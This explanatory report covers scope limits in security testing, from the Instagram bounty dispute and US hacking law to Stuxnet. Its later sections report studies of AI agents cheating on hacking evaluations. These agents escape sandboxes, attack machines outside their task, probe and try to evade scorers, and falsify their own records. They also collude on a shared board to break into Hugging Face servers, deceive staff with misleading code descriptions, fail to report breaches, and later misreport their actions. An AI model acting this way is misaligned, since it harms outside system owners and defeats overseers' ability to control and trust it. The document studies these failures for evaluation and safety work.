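Wes Wineberg's dispute with Facebook over Instagram was about how far he could go after finding a valid flaw, not about who owned the systems. In particular, they disagreed about whether he could use the storage keys he found to download data.

In its published terms, Facebook asked researchers to make a good-faith effort to avoid privacy violations and disruption to others. The terms did not cover PTES's question about what to do after a successful break-in. Wineberg considered his further exploration legitimate research into how serious the flaw was. SC Media's *Mutiny on the Bug Bounty* quotes him as saying it had given him "basically all of Instagram's secret key material". Alex Stamos replied for Facebook that the programme did not authorize intentional removal of data and that taking it did nothing to help fix the original flaw.

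PTES's comparison with the vault makes Stamos's argument the stronger one, at least about the downloads. Wineberg could have reported that the keys were readable and asked whether Facebook wanted him to try them. But the programme's terms had been much less clear than the rule Stamos stated afterwards. A bug bounty has no scoping meeting where a researcher could raise the question, so its text has to specify the limits more fully than an ordinary testing contract does.

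Stamos contacted the chief executive of Synack, a security company for which Wineberg worked on contract. Wineberg alleged that Stamos warned of legal repercussions if the findings came out, eWeek reports. Facebook accused Wineberg of deliberately withholding bugs from its team, according to SecurityWeek. Wineberg published the findings anyway. Facebook paid only for the first flaw, and the dispute ended without a court ruling on what Facebook's terms had allowed.

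### The legal line in the United States

A court would have started with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided what "exceeds" means. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His department let him use the database, but only for police work.

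The court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the Act. A person exceeds authorized access by entering a part of a computer that is off limits to them, and misusing a part they may enter is not enough. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. Under this provision, the person's purpose is largely irrelevant, although acting with a bad purpose can break other laws or get someone fired.

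In its ruling, the court declined to decide whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, count as limits on access, or whether written limits in a contract or policy count too. If only technical barriers count, a tester who breaks a written rule while using access that the client provided may have breached the contract without committing this crime. If written limits also count, the tester's criminal liability could depend on the wording of the rules of engagement.

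In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws to extort a system's owner does not qualify. The policy makes purpose matter again, but only in federal prosecutors' decisions about whom to charge. It doesn't stop companies from suing, and it doesn't bind the states, so it would not have protected DeMercurio and Wynn, whom Iowa charged under its own burglary and trespass laws.

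### When the owner never consents

A state that breaks into an adversary's network deliberately authorizes entry to something it doesn't own, which the Iowa courts did by mistake. Here, permission means that the state has allowed its own people to act. Under Britain's Intelligence Services Act 1994, for example, a minister can authorize acts abroad for which a person would otherwise be liable in the United Kingdom. The authorization does not make the act legal in the country where the target is.

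The National Cyber Force, a partnership between Britain's armed forces and intelligence agencies, carries out the country's offensive cyber operations. Its 2023 statement, *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, commits it to operations that are accountable, precise and calibrated. Accountable operations follow domestic and international law and are subject to ministerial approval and outside oversight. Precision concerns an operation's timing and targeting, and calibration requires the force to assess the operation's likely impact, including the risk of escalation. These principles cover some of what a client would negotiate with a tester. But the orders for particular operations remain secret, so the public cannot compare them with the principles.

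International law is supposed to protect the countries an operation passes through on its way to the target. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of experts set out how they think existing law applies to cyber operations, is influential but not binding. Under its rules, a state must not violate another's sovereignty by cyber means. In an armed conflict, the rules also forbid attacks on infrastructure in neutral countries, although merely sending data through such a country over the public internet is generally acceptable. The experts could not agree on whether an operation violates sovereignty if it causes neither physical damage nor a loss of function.

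The British government goes further and denies that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations. Its attorney general said in 2018 that current international law contained no specific prohibition for them beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. An operation that leaves dormant code on computers in a third country might therefore be lawful on the British view and unlawful on the view of some of the manual's experts, and states have no client to ask about the difference, as human testers do.

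Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and was discovered in 2010, had limits written into its code. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. The security company Symantec analyzed the program and found that it sabotaged machinery only when it detected particular industrial controllers attached to motor drives from two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish, and the drives were running at unusually high speeds. It was also set to stop spreading after a date in June 2012.

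These checks limited the sabotage much more tightly than the spread. Natanz was not connected to the internet, so the program had to copy itself between computers and removable drives until it reached the target machines. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly 40 percent of them outside Iran. The program was not built to sabotage anything the owners of these computers ran, but they had not agreed to the infection and had to remove it.

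Whether Stuxnet exceeded its scope depends on what its operator had permitted, and nobody has published the order. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that officials blamed a programming error for the program's escape from Natanz. If they were right, the operator had meant to limit both where the program went and what it did, but only the limit on what it did held. The operator may instead have accepted some wider spread in order to reach an isolated site, and we cannot tell which from the program's behaviour alone.

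### What people add to the text

Stuxnet could follow only the limits its programmers had built in, but human testers also bring professional habits that no contract needs to spell out. DeMercurio and Wynn stayed at the courthouse after the alarm, came out with their hands raised and offered to show the deputies the rules of engagement on a laptop. A burglar with the same tools would presumably have left. Their behavior made their purpose clear to people who had never seen the contract, and six officers accepted it before the sheriff arrived.

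Testers also have a personal reason to be careful. PTES tells testers to check the law wherever a target is located, because the tester "ultimately will have to answer for any transgressions". The consequences can outlast a trial. CyberScoop's *The long-lasting consequences of Coalfire's Iowa pentest fiasco* (2020) reports that DeMercurio's application for a security clearance had stalled and that Wynn had not done a physical test since his arrest. An agent has no career or criminal record to protect, so this pressure falls on its operator, who may not be watching when the agent reaches a limit.

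Finally, people can phone someone to check whether an intrusion is permitted. A call to Shirley nearly ended the courthouse incident within half an hour of the first officer's arrival. But KrebsOnSecurity, quoting an earlier Ars Technica report, says that another contact on the letter did not answer and a third doubted the men had permission for a physical break-in. All three contacts worked for the client, so a call to the county before the test would have been more useful, because it would have reached the people who disputed the client's right to give permission.

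Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company would probably insist on informing law enforcement before testing public bodies, and that it was reconsidering when it could rely on a client's word without a lawyer's review. Chris Nickerson, one of the founders of PTES, complained that the industry still had no good standard from which a newcomer would learn to ask whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agreed. PTES includes questions about whether a building is shared, which floors are in scope and who employs the guards, but its list for physical tests has no question about who owns the building.

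## How often do agents break the rules of a hacking task, and by which routes?

The system card for OpenAI's o1 models, a report on the safety tests that preceded their release in September 2024, describes an early case (OpenAI, 2024). In a capture-the-flag task, the model o1-preview had to exploit a flaw in software on a remote target. A bug in OpenAI's test system stopped the target from starting, so the task was impossible.

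The model couldn't connect to the target, so it searched the network for it. It came across the test host, the computer running the task's programs, where a misconfiguration had left a management interface open. The model used this interface to find the broken target and briefly tried to repair it. When that failed, it launched a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the flag, then read the flag from the copy's output.

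OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from a model. It also saw elements of power seeking, because when the goal proved impossible, the model gained access to the host and used it in an unexpected way. Both descriptions seem fair. OpenAI's account mentions no rule against using the host, and a system administrator with a broken server might do much the same. But the flag was no longer evidence that the model could exploit the flaw.

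OpenAI treated other unexpected solutions in the same tests as ordinary ones. Most of the solutions that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen, such as a simple way through a challenge designed to require an advanced programming technique. The route through the host differed because it went against OpenAI's intentions as well as those of the challenge designers.

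This case involved a research version of o1-preview without the extra safety training that the released model received. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that it had not observed this kind of reward hacking when it tested the full o1 model on its hacking tasks. The behaviour still appeared in later models, and by 2026 AISI was counting instances of it.

### AISI's rates for five models

AISI's July 2026 study counts an action as cheating only if it is out of scope or explicitly against the rules, and the model takes it to reach the goal through a shortcut, workaround or unintended solution that the task should not permit. An agent that accessed the wrong machine by accident and gained nothing would not clearly qualify. The definition does not require intent to deceive. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat.

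AISI used another language model to find cheating in thousands of long records. This monitor read everything a model wrote and did during a run, then labelled the whole run and individual actions. AISI estimated how much the monitor missed by testing it on cheating that people had already identified. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds, which assumes that false alarms don't outnumber misses. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. This was sensible, since the language-model judge in ScopeBench flagged too many runs.

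AISI ran each model 475 times. The table's rates come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which gives a count only for GPT-5.4. The other counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | about 60 | 12.6% |
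| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | about 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | about 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | about 37 | 7.8% |

The models attempted to cheat in about one run in nine. If the runs were independent, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would probably not be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the gaps among OpenAI's three models. Repeated runs of the same task are not really independent, because a badly built task can make every model that tries it more likely to cheat.

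These are rates of attempts. AISI reviews the records behind its published capability results by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated in those results without being caught.

### Whose limits each route breaks

AISI lists three common routes: searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system that is not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) adds working around network restrictions and guessing. They differ in whose limits they break:

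| Route | Whose limits it breaks |
|---|---|
| Searching for a published answer | The operator's only, since the website is working as its designers intended |
| Guessing the flag | The operator's only, since the guess defeats no system's design |
| Probing the evaluation software | The operator's twice over, as author of the rules and as the party responsible for the software |
| Working around network restrictions | The operator's twice over, for the same reason |
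| Attacking a machine that is not the target | The operator's and those of the machine's owner, who may be an outsider |

An agent that looks up the answer to a hacking task ruins the measurement of its skill but doesn't harm anyone's computer. Looking up the answer might be acceptable when testing a client's network, because penetration testers are expected to read what others have published about a flaw.

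In The Decoder's reading of AISI's data, OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Anthropic's models mostly got around sandbox restrictions. Sol searched for solutions the most, which The Decoder connects with the intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, where OpenAI models looked for the solution to a benchmark. Mythos Preview had a low overall rate of violations, but an unusually high share of them fitted none of the main categories, so the low rate doesn't mean that its cheating was milder. Models often tried several routes during the evaluation, sometimes within one run.

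The most striking case again began with an evaluator's mistake. AISI had misconfigured a task and made it impossible. One model, which AISI does not name, wrote and ran code on a service on the open internet to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure from outside. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage and leaked nothing. AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

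Like o1-preview, this model faced a task with no permitted solution and turned to the evaluator's own machines. However, o1-preview found an open interface on a network it was already using, while the model in AISI's test had to leave that network and approach from elsewhere, which is much harder to describe as troubleshooting. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, after a separate incident in July, the institute tightened its control of internet access and began monitoring runs as they happen.

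### What the models said when asked

AISI also asked the models whether they had taken any prohibited or suspicious actions. The models did not consistently acknowledge their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

The common answer that an action was allowed could reflect a misunderstanding or be an excuse for something the model had recognised as forbidden. A model's written reasoning might help to show which, but often none of it dealt with the action. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87 percent of its cheating cases, because it decides how much to write before each step. Sol's reasoning showed no sign of an unauthorised action in 40 percent of its cases. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

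In some runs, the agent's reasoning suggests that it didn't misunderstand the rules. Sol once questioned whether using a particular control interface would violate the stated rules, then chose a different action that was also prohibited. Mythos Preview recognised the rules in some cases but made exceptions that it considered acceptable. Exceptions are harder to judge, because people also decide that a rule can't have been meant for their case, and they may be right if the rule is badly drafted.

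A model's later explanations deserve less weight than the reasoning it wrote before acting. It gives them in reply to a question that hints it may have done something wrong, and they may not describe what led to the action. So "it was allowed" is weak evidence that the model made an honest mistake, and also weak evidence that it is making an excuse, especially if it wrote nothing beforehand. A better test is to make the rules clearer and see how much of the cheating remains.

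### Rules that the evaluator never wrote down

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the records of its past tests for cheating and published the results in December 2025. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, the summary by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. Unlike AISI's definition, this one does not depend on a scope or a rule.

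In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, several language models reviewed each record alongside the intended solution and rated from 1 to 10 how confident they were that it showed cheating. CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked every case in which the cheating had succeeded.

Successful cheating was rare on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past contests. CAISI found four cases, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its o3, in 0.3 percent of the records. In each case the model found a flag or a walkthrough online. For comparison, on SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to repair real software, o3 looked up later versions of the code in two tasks, and o4-mini tailored its repairs to the scorer's tests in five.

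The rate was higher, at 4.8 percent, on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where an agent must exploit a specified, publicly known flaw. The scorer checked whether the agent had produced a certain effect, such as making the target server unresponsive. At least five models, including Claude Opus 4, produced the effect without using the specified flaw, for instance by overwhelming the server with data. They attacked the right machine, so a list of permitted addresses would not have stopped them. The records covered only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes, so a few flawed tasks could account for much of the rate.

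Failed attempts were far more common. All 14 models that CAISI examined for guessing tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but never correctly. Some models edited a copy of the target's source code that CAISI had given them to study, presumably trying to weaken the real target.

CAISI's prompts did not forbid agents from looking up Cybench flags online or require them to use the specified flaw on CVE-Bench. The agents therefore broke no clear written rule in the successes that CAISI counts as cheating on these two tests. These successes show that some scores were invalid, but not that the agents would disobey an instruction.

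Other rules in CAISI's prompts were too broad. The CVE-Bench prompt barred agents from looking up any additional information about the flaw, although human researchers would often download the program's source code and CAISI considered that legitimate. An agent that obeyed would have been at a disadvantage that CAISI didn't intend. CAISI's *Background* also notes that loopholes in effect penalise models that stay closer to the intent of their instructions.

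CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises evaluators to state "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce". CAISI's new CVE-Bench prompt allows agents to download and inspect the source code but not to look up analyses of the flaw or ready-made exploits. The prompt also says that causing the right effect by any other means will count as a failure. CAISI puts rules in labelled blocks, separate from hints. It recommends enforcing them by reviewing the records or having a language model fail any run that breaks them, because otherwise a model can raise its score by ignoring the rules.

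The clearer prompts also reduced false alarms from CAISI's reviewer models. Ambiguous rules are hard for both reviewers and agents to interpret, so some of the cheating that evaluators record may be disagreement about what the rules mean.

### What clearer rules changed

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the security company Dreadnode, measured how much a written rule reduces cheating. The researchers gave 22 models tools for searching the web and had each one attempt 23 Cybench tasks under three prompts. One prompt had no rule about cheating. Another told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the task's infrastructure. The strictest listed the prohibited actions in more detail and warned that any of them meant automatic failure.

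The researchers combined a language-model judge with automatic searches for suspicious actions, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements. They excluded one model from the results for the short rule because it ended most of its runs without acting.

| Prompt | Runs with attempted cheating | Tasks passed | Passed with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 210 | 78 |
| Short rule | 18.6% | 204 | 30 |
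| Detailed list and warning | 8.5% | 185 | 11 |

With no rule in the prompt, 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating, though that word is too strong for some cases because the agents had a search tool and nobody had told them not to use it for answers. The share fell to 18.6 percent when the prompt prohibited such shortcuts, which suggests that many of the agents had not treated them as forbidden until then. The further fall under the strictest prompt is harder to interpret because that prompt added both detail and a threat of automatic failure. Agents may have understood the rule better, or they may have been avoiding the penalty.

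Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain most of the cheating that remained under the strictest prompt, because eight models still passed at least one task by cheating after reading a list of what they must not do. Kouremetis and colleagues also found that cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the infrastructure, and they suggest that prompts redirect the disposition to cheat. The shift could have a simpler cause, though. If a ban on searching works better than a ban on probing, probing will make up more of the remaining cases even if no agent switches.

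The models responded very differently to the rules. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat on 65.2 percent of tasks with no rule, 8.7 percent with the short rule and none with the strictest. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose from 30.4 percent with no rule to 69.6 percent with the short rule, then fell to zero with the strictest. Each model tried each task only once per prompt, so a single task changes its rate by more than four percentage points, but that can't plausibly account for a jump as large as Gemini's. An operator who tested the short rule only on Opus would have had no warning that it could be followed by more cheating in another model.

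The experiment also shows that agents sometimes cheat on tasks they can solve honestly. With no rule, Opus passed 19 tasks, 11 of them by cheating. With the short rule, it passed 20 of the 23 without cheating and failed the other three, so it must have honestly solved at least eight of the 11 tasks on which it had cheated before.

### How much depends on the label

This complicates the usual remedy of counting a cheated pass as a failure. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting a "solve rate" that includes only clean passes. With no rule, Opus would get credit for eight tasks, although it could do at least 20. The solve rate fairly records the agent's honest passes but can badly understate its ability.

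METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated using the same harness. The evaluation estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. These are software tasks rather than break-ins, but Sol sometimes used an exploit. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it.

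METR counts both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows as cheating. Its estimate depends on what it does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

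METR's standard method counts the runs as failures, which assumes that Sol could not have done those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have done all of them honestly. Discarding them avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

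The label also explains much of the spread between the hacking studies. CAISI's 0.3 percent is the share of all Cybench records in which cheating produced a solution. Kouremetis and colleagues' 37.1 percent is the share of passes that involved cheating, among newer models with a search tool and no rule. AISI's 7.8 to 14.1 percent covers all attempts, successful or not, in tasks with a stated scope and rules. None of these figures is a general rate of rule-breaking by agents. METR believes even the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

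The models in such tests may also differ from the public versions. Evaluators often reduce safeguards for hacking tests, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. OpenAI gave METR access to a "railfree" version of Sol as well as the final one, and the version of o1-preview that went through the test host lacked the released model's safety training. In its account of the study, AISI does not specify which safeguards were active, so its rates may not carry over to the released products. Removing safeguards against harmful requests may or may not affect how likely a model is to cheat.

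Operators can also leave safeguards off by accident. Xbow, a company whose agents look for flaws in clients' systems with permission, forgot to switch on its guardrails during a lab test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that its agent broke into a system, stole credentials and used them to map and probe the target's Slack workspace.

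## Do agents stop when they recognise that a route is out of scope?

Agents often continue after recognising that a route is out of scope. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Many of them wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. A few limited what they did there, and at least one declined to take part.

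The fullest account of the agents' reasoning is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined the records of about 1,300 agents, mostly with the help of AI. They published on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own technical report on the incident.

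### One permitted flaw per task

The agents were working on a hacking benchmark called *ExploitGym* (2026). Each of its 898 tasks is built from a real flaw in an ordinary program, in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, or in the core of the Linux operating system. Capture-the-flag puzzles, by contrast, usually have invented flaws in fairly small programs.

Each ExploitGym task names one flaw, which the agent must use to get a flag from the target. OpenAI's instructions said that any other approach would fail. The benchmark measures whether an agent can turn a given flaw into a working attack, so using any other flaw is out of scope, even in the right program on the right machine.

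An agent can exploit the wrong flaw without meaning to. *CyberGym* (2025), which describes a similar benchmark, reports that agents asked to trigger one flaw sometimes trigger another by accident. Using the wrong flaw is therefore weak evidence that an agent meant to cheat. Breaking into another company's servers is stronger evidence, because it is much harder to do by accident.

Some of the tasks are impossible, because many software flaws are useless to an intruder and it can be hard to tell in advance which ones are. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be exploited through the named flaw, which would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks.

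### From a broken task to a break-in

OpenAI launched the runs on 7 July with at least tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. The company left off the filters that block hacking requests in its public products. It also left off its usual standing instructions, which it later found make such attacks much rarer. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

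All the agents could install software from the same internal store. On 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible because the target threw away everything the named flaw produced. It had noticed traces of other agents in the store, and it left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing to each other. About 1,200 eventually used this improvised message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

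Agents also found a way through the store to the internet. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face login credentials that were already exposed online. Early the next morning, the same agent found a flaw that made a Hugging Face server disclose private data. Hundreds of other agents dropped their projects to help, and by the afternoon they could run their own commands on the company's servers. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 percent of them joined in.

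According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own evaluation until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

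### The check that OpenAI never ran

As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, an agent could have received a perfect score without attacking anyone, by submitting a flag it had calculated. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could calculate the right one for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read each agent's record to see whether the named flaw had produced the flag, a check that OpenAI had not implemented.

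The agents spent several days trying to get past a check that didn't exist. They built easier versions of their targets and looked for ways to swap them in. They set up scripts to report on the scoring program after an agent had submitted its answer. Some also tried falsifying the records of their own actions and succeeded on a small scale. They were interested in Hugging Face because they hoped it stored records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scoring worked.

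CAISI advises against stating rules that the evaluator will not enforce. Here the agents assumed that OpenAI would enforce the rule, and this kept them from the simplest kind of cheating. If they had known that OpenAI would not enforce it, they would probably have spoiled the evaluation, but they might have left Hugging Face alone.

The earlier calculation that a large enough penalty would deter an agent assumes a fixed chance of detection. But these agents treated detection as one more system to defeat, so a larger penalty would have given them more reason to try to evade it.

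The penalty that the agents imagined also gave an agent no reason to avoid further violations once it had seen the calculated flag. They believed that seeing the flag was enough to disqualify an agent, because the scorer would find it in the agent's record. They called such an agent "poisoned". A poisoned agent thought that it could no longer pass honestly, so it had nothing to lose by breaking more rules. Economists who study crime call this a failure of marginal deterrence, which occurs when the first offence already carries the maximum penalty.

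Other agents used this argument to recruit volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' runs. One agent told a hesitant volunteer that the volunteer had no score to lose and could save hundreds of others. The volunteer mentioned fairness and the value to the group in its reasoning, and it appears to have agreed. Wijk and colleagues also found agents that gave up some chance of passing their own task so they could collect information for the rest. These choices don't fit an agent that cares only about its own score, although the group's aim was plainly reward hacking.

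### What the agents wrote about scope

One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's infrastructure). Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded OpenAI had meant the attack, or any other cheating, to be part of the task. The incident therefore differs from those in which agents were mistaken about which systems were real or permitted.

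Neither reason in the second quotation amounts to permission. Hugging Face's servers were off limits even though the task was impossible, and the agent's peers had no authority to widen the scope. Yet agents often treated the board as an authority. The rules they had developed for sharing work there let an agent put a project on hold or veto a plan. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service reasoned that no hold applied and that the board did not prohibit using them outside Hugging Face, but the board could not give it permission to do so.

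An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training agents to collaborate might explain why they accepted one another's assignments. The investigators did not test this explanation. OpenAI had withdrawn the research model after the incident, so the investigators could not rerun it with the board removed or with a solvable task. The agents' written reasons are good evidence of what they noticed but weaker evidence of why they acted.

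The finding about scope comes from a scan of only 10 to 30 records, drawn from an early set of about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The scan can show that agents often recognised the boundary, but not what share of the 700 did.

People also read very little of the evidence. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These analysts made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one record, an agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking title, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

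Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. However, an analyst that was too charitable to an agent would be more likely to hide the agent's admission that it was out of scope than to invent one. The same bias would make reports of restraint less trustworthy.

OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could see and publish. It chose the dates and allowed them to quote only 30 excerpts of reasoning word for word, so many of the published examples are paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

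### What the agents hoped to find

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst read the records of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. The analyst could label an agent with several motives. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
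| Solutions, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI gives a simpler motive, saying that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues think most agents were more interested in how the scorer worked. They asked the analyst to choose one main motive for each agent, and it chose the scorer for around 60 percent and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30 percent.

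The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The totals in the table mean that at least 86 of the 100 agents expressed both interests. The categories also overlap, because a record of someone else's run might contain a solution or show how the scorer had judged it. Still, many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, and an impossible task has no solution to steal. The scorer is therefore the more plausible main target by 11 July.

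OpenAI's account may fit the start of the episode better. On 8 July, agents were already using the board to ask for evaluation material stored at Hugging Face. The search for credentials began the next day, when an agent wanted to open a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, which shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The emphasis could have shifted as more agents with impossible tasks arrived.

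The difference matters mainly for prevention. An evaluator who thinks that agents are looking for the answers will restrict access to the answers. This wouldn't have deterred an agent that could already calculate its flag and was checking whether the scorer would accept it.

Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help, which is worrying because it suggests that a weak reason can be enough for an agent to override a limit. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that old records might hold something useful for its task and that, even if they didn't, it had plenty of budget left and could help the others.

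### Why no agent told a human

The investigators searched all of the roughly 1,300 records for agents that considered telling a person about the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six such agents, and none of them told anyone.

One of these agents noticed exposed credentials but reasoned that reporting them was not its task. Another described what it had found as a massive security breach and considered notifying someone, but it concluded that there was no user to tell and did not look for another way to report it. Some agents reported problems to the board instead. One saw a private key in some logs and asked for urgent containment, but it addressed the request to the group that had probably caused the leak.

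An operator could at least give its agents someone to contact, as PTES recommends for human testers. This would have removed one excuse, but it would have affected only agents that thought of reporting, and almost none did. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes asked for permission and went ahead without an answer, which suggests that a contact alone would not be enough.

### Limits that held

Recognising a limit did sometimes change what happened, as three agents show. One saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face. It described this as malicious activity and decided not to get involved.

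Another agent obtained a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's working machines. It decided not to, because doing so was not part of its task and posed a huge ethical risk. But it kept investigating the company's systems with credentials it had no right to use.

In the third case, an agent found email credentials on a server that the group had broken into. It considered politely emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, then worried that emailing a real researcher might count as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). It asked for consent on the board. Another agent vetoed the idea for the same reason and advised it to get the data only through Hugging Face, and the first agent obeyed. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that objected had also found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way in.

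The evidence that these agents had a rule against deceiving people is poor. They gave malicious code misleading descriptions that Hugging Face's staff might read. To request access to a dataset, one agent chose a stolen account that looked more established and was therefore more likely to be approved, which is also a way of deceiving the dataset's owner. The veto blocked an email, but similar deception continued through Hugging Face's own forms.

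Nor can an operator rely on agents in general to avoid manipulating people, as the invented identities in AISI's July incident showed.

A better explanation is that the agents held back from actions they hardly needed. Rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines would not have helped an agent learn about the scorer, and might have cut off its access. The group could pursue the dataset in other ways without sending the email. Staying out of Hugging Face altogether, however, would have meant abandoning what looked like the most promising project on the board. On this explanation, an agent that leaves the machines alone now might delete them if that were the only way to pass.

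The severity and visibility of the harm could also have affected whether the agents stopped. Deleting a company's machines causes obvious damage, and an email reaches a particular person, while copying private data may look harmless to the agent. Three cases are too few to separate this explanation from how much the agents stood to lose by stopping. A useful experiment would compare a task in which the only route to the flag does visible harm with one in which the harmful route is convenient but not necessary.

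The agent that refused to join fits neither explanation well, since it gave up any benefit from the attack and objected to the intrusion itself. It may have refused partly because it came across the uploads as someone else's suspicious conduct, while most agents encountered the attack as a group project with work already divided up and places to fill. This is a guess based on one paraphrased passage of reasoning.

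Asking before acting also helped with the email, because a single objection stopped it. But this depended on someone having time to object. In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan and said it would go ahead unless another agent vetoed it. It waited about 40 seconds, heard nothing and proceeded.

Wijk and colleagues found that some other agents made small changes to their plans on ethical grounds but continued the attack. They concluded that such concerns rarely limited what agents did. Even this conclusion could overstate the agents' restraint, because the AI analysts may have been too generous.

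### How much the impossible tasks explain

OpenAI has tried ExploitGym with many models, and none has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks make up 22 percent of the benchmark, but OpenAI reports that they account for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If both figures count distinct tasks, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

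$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

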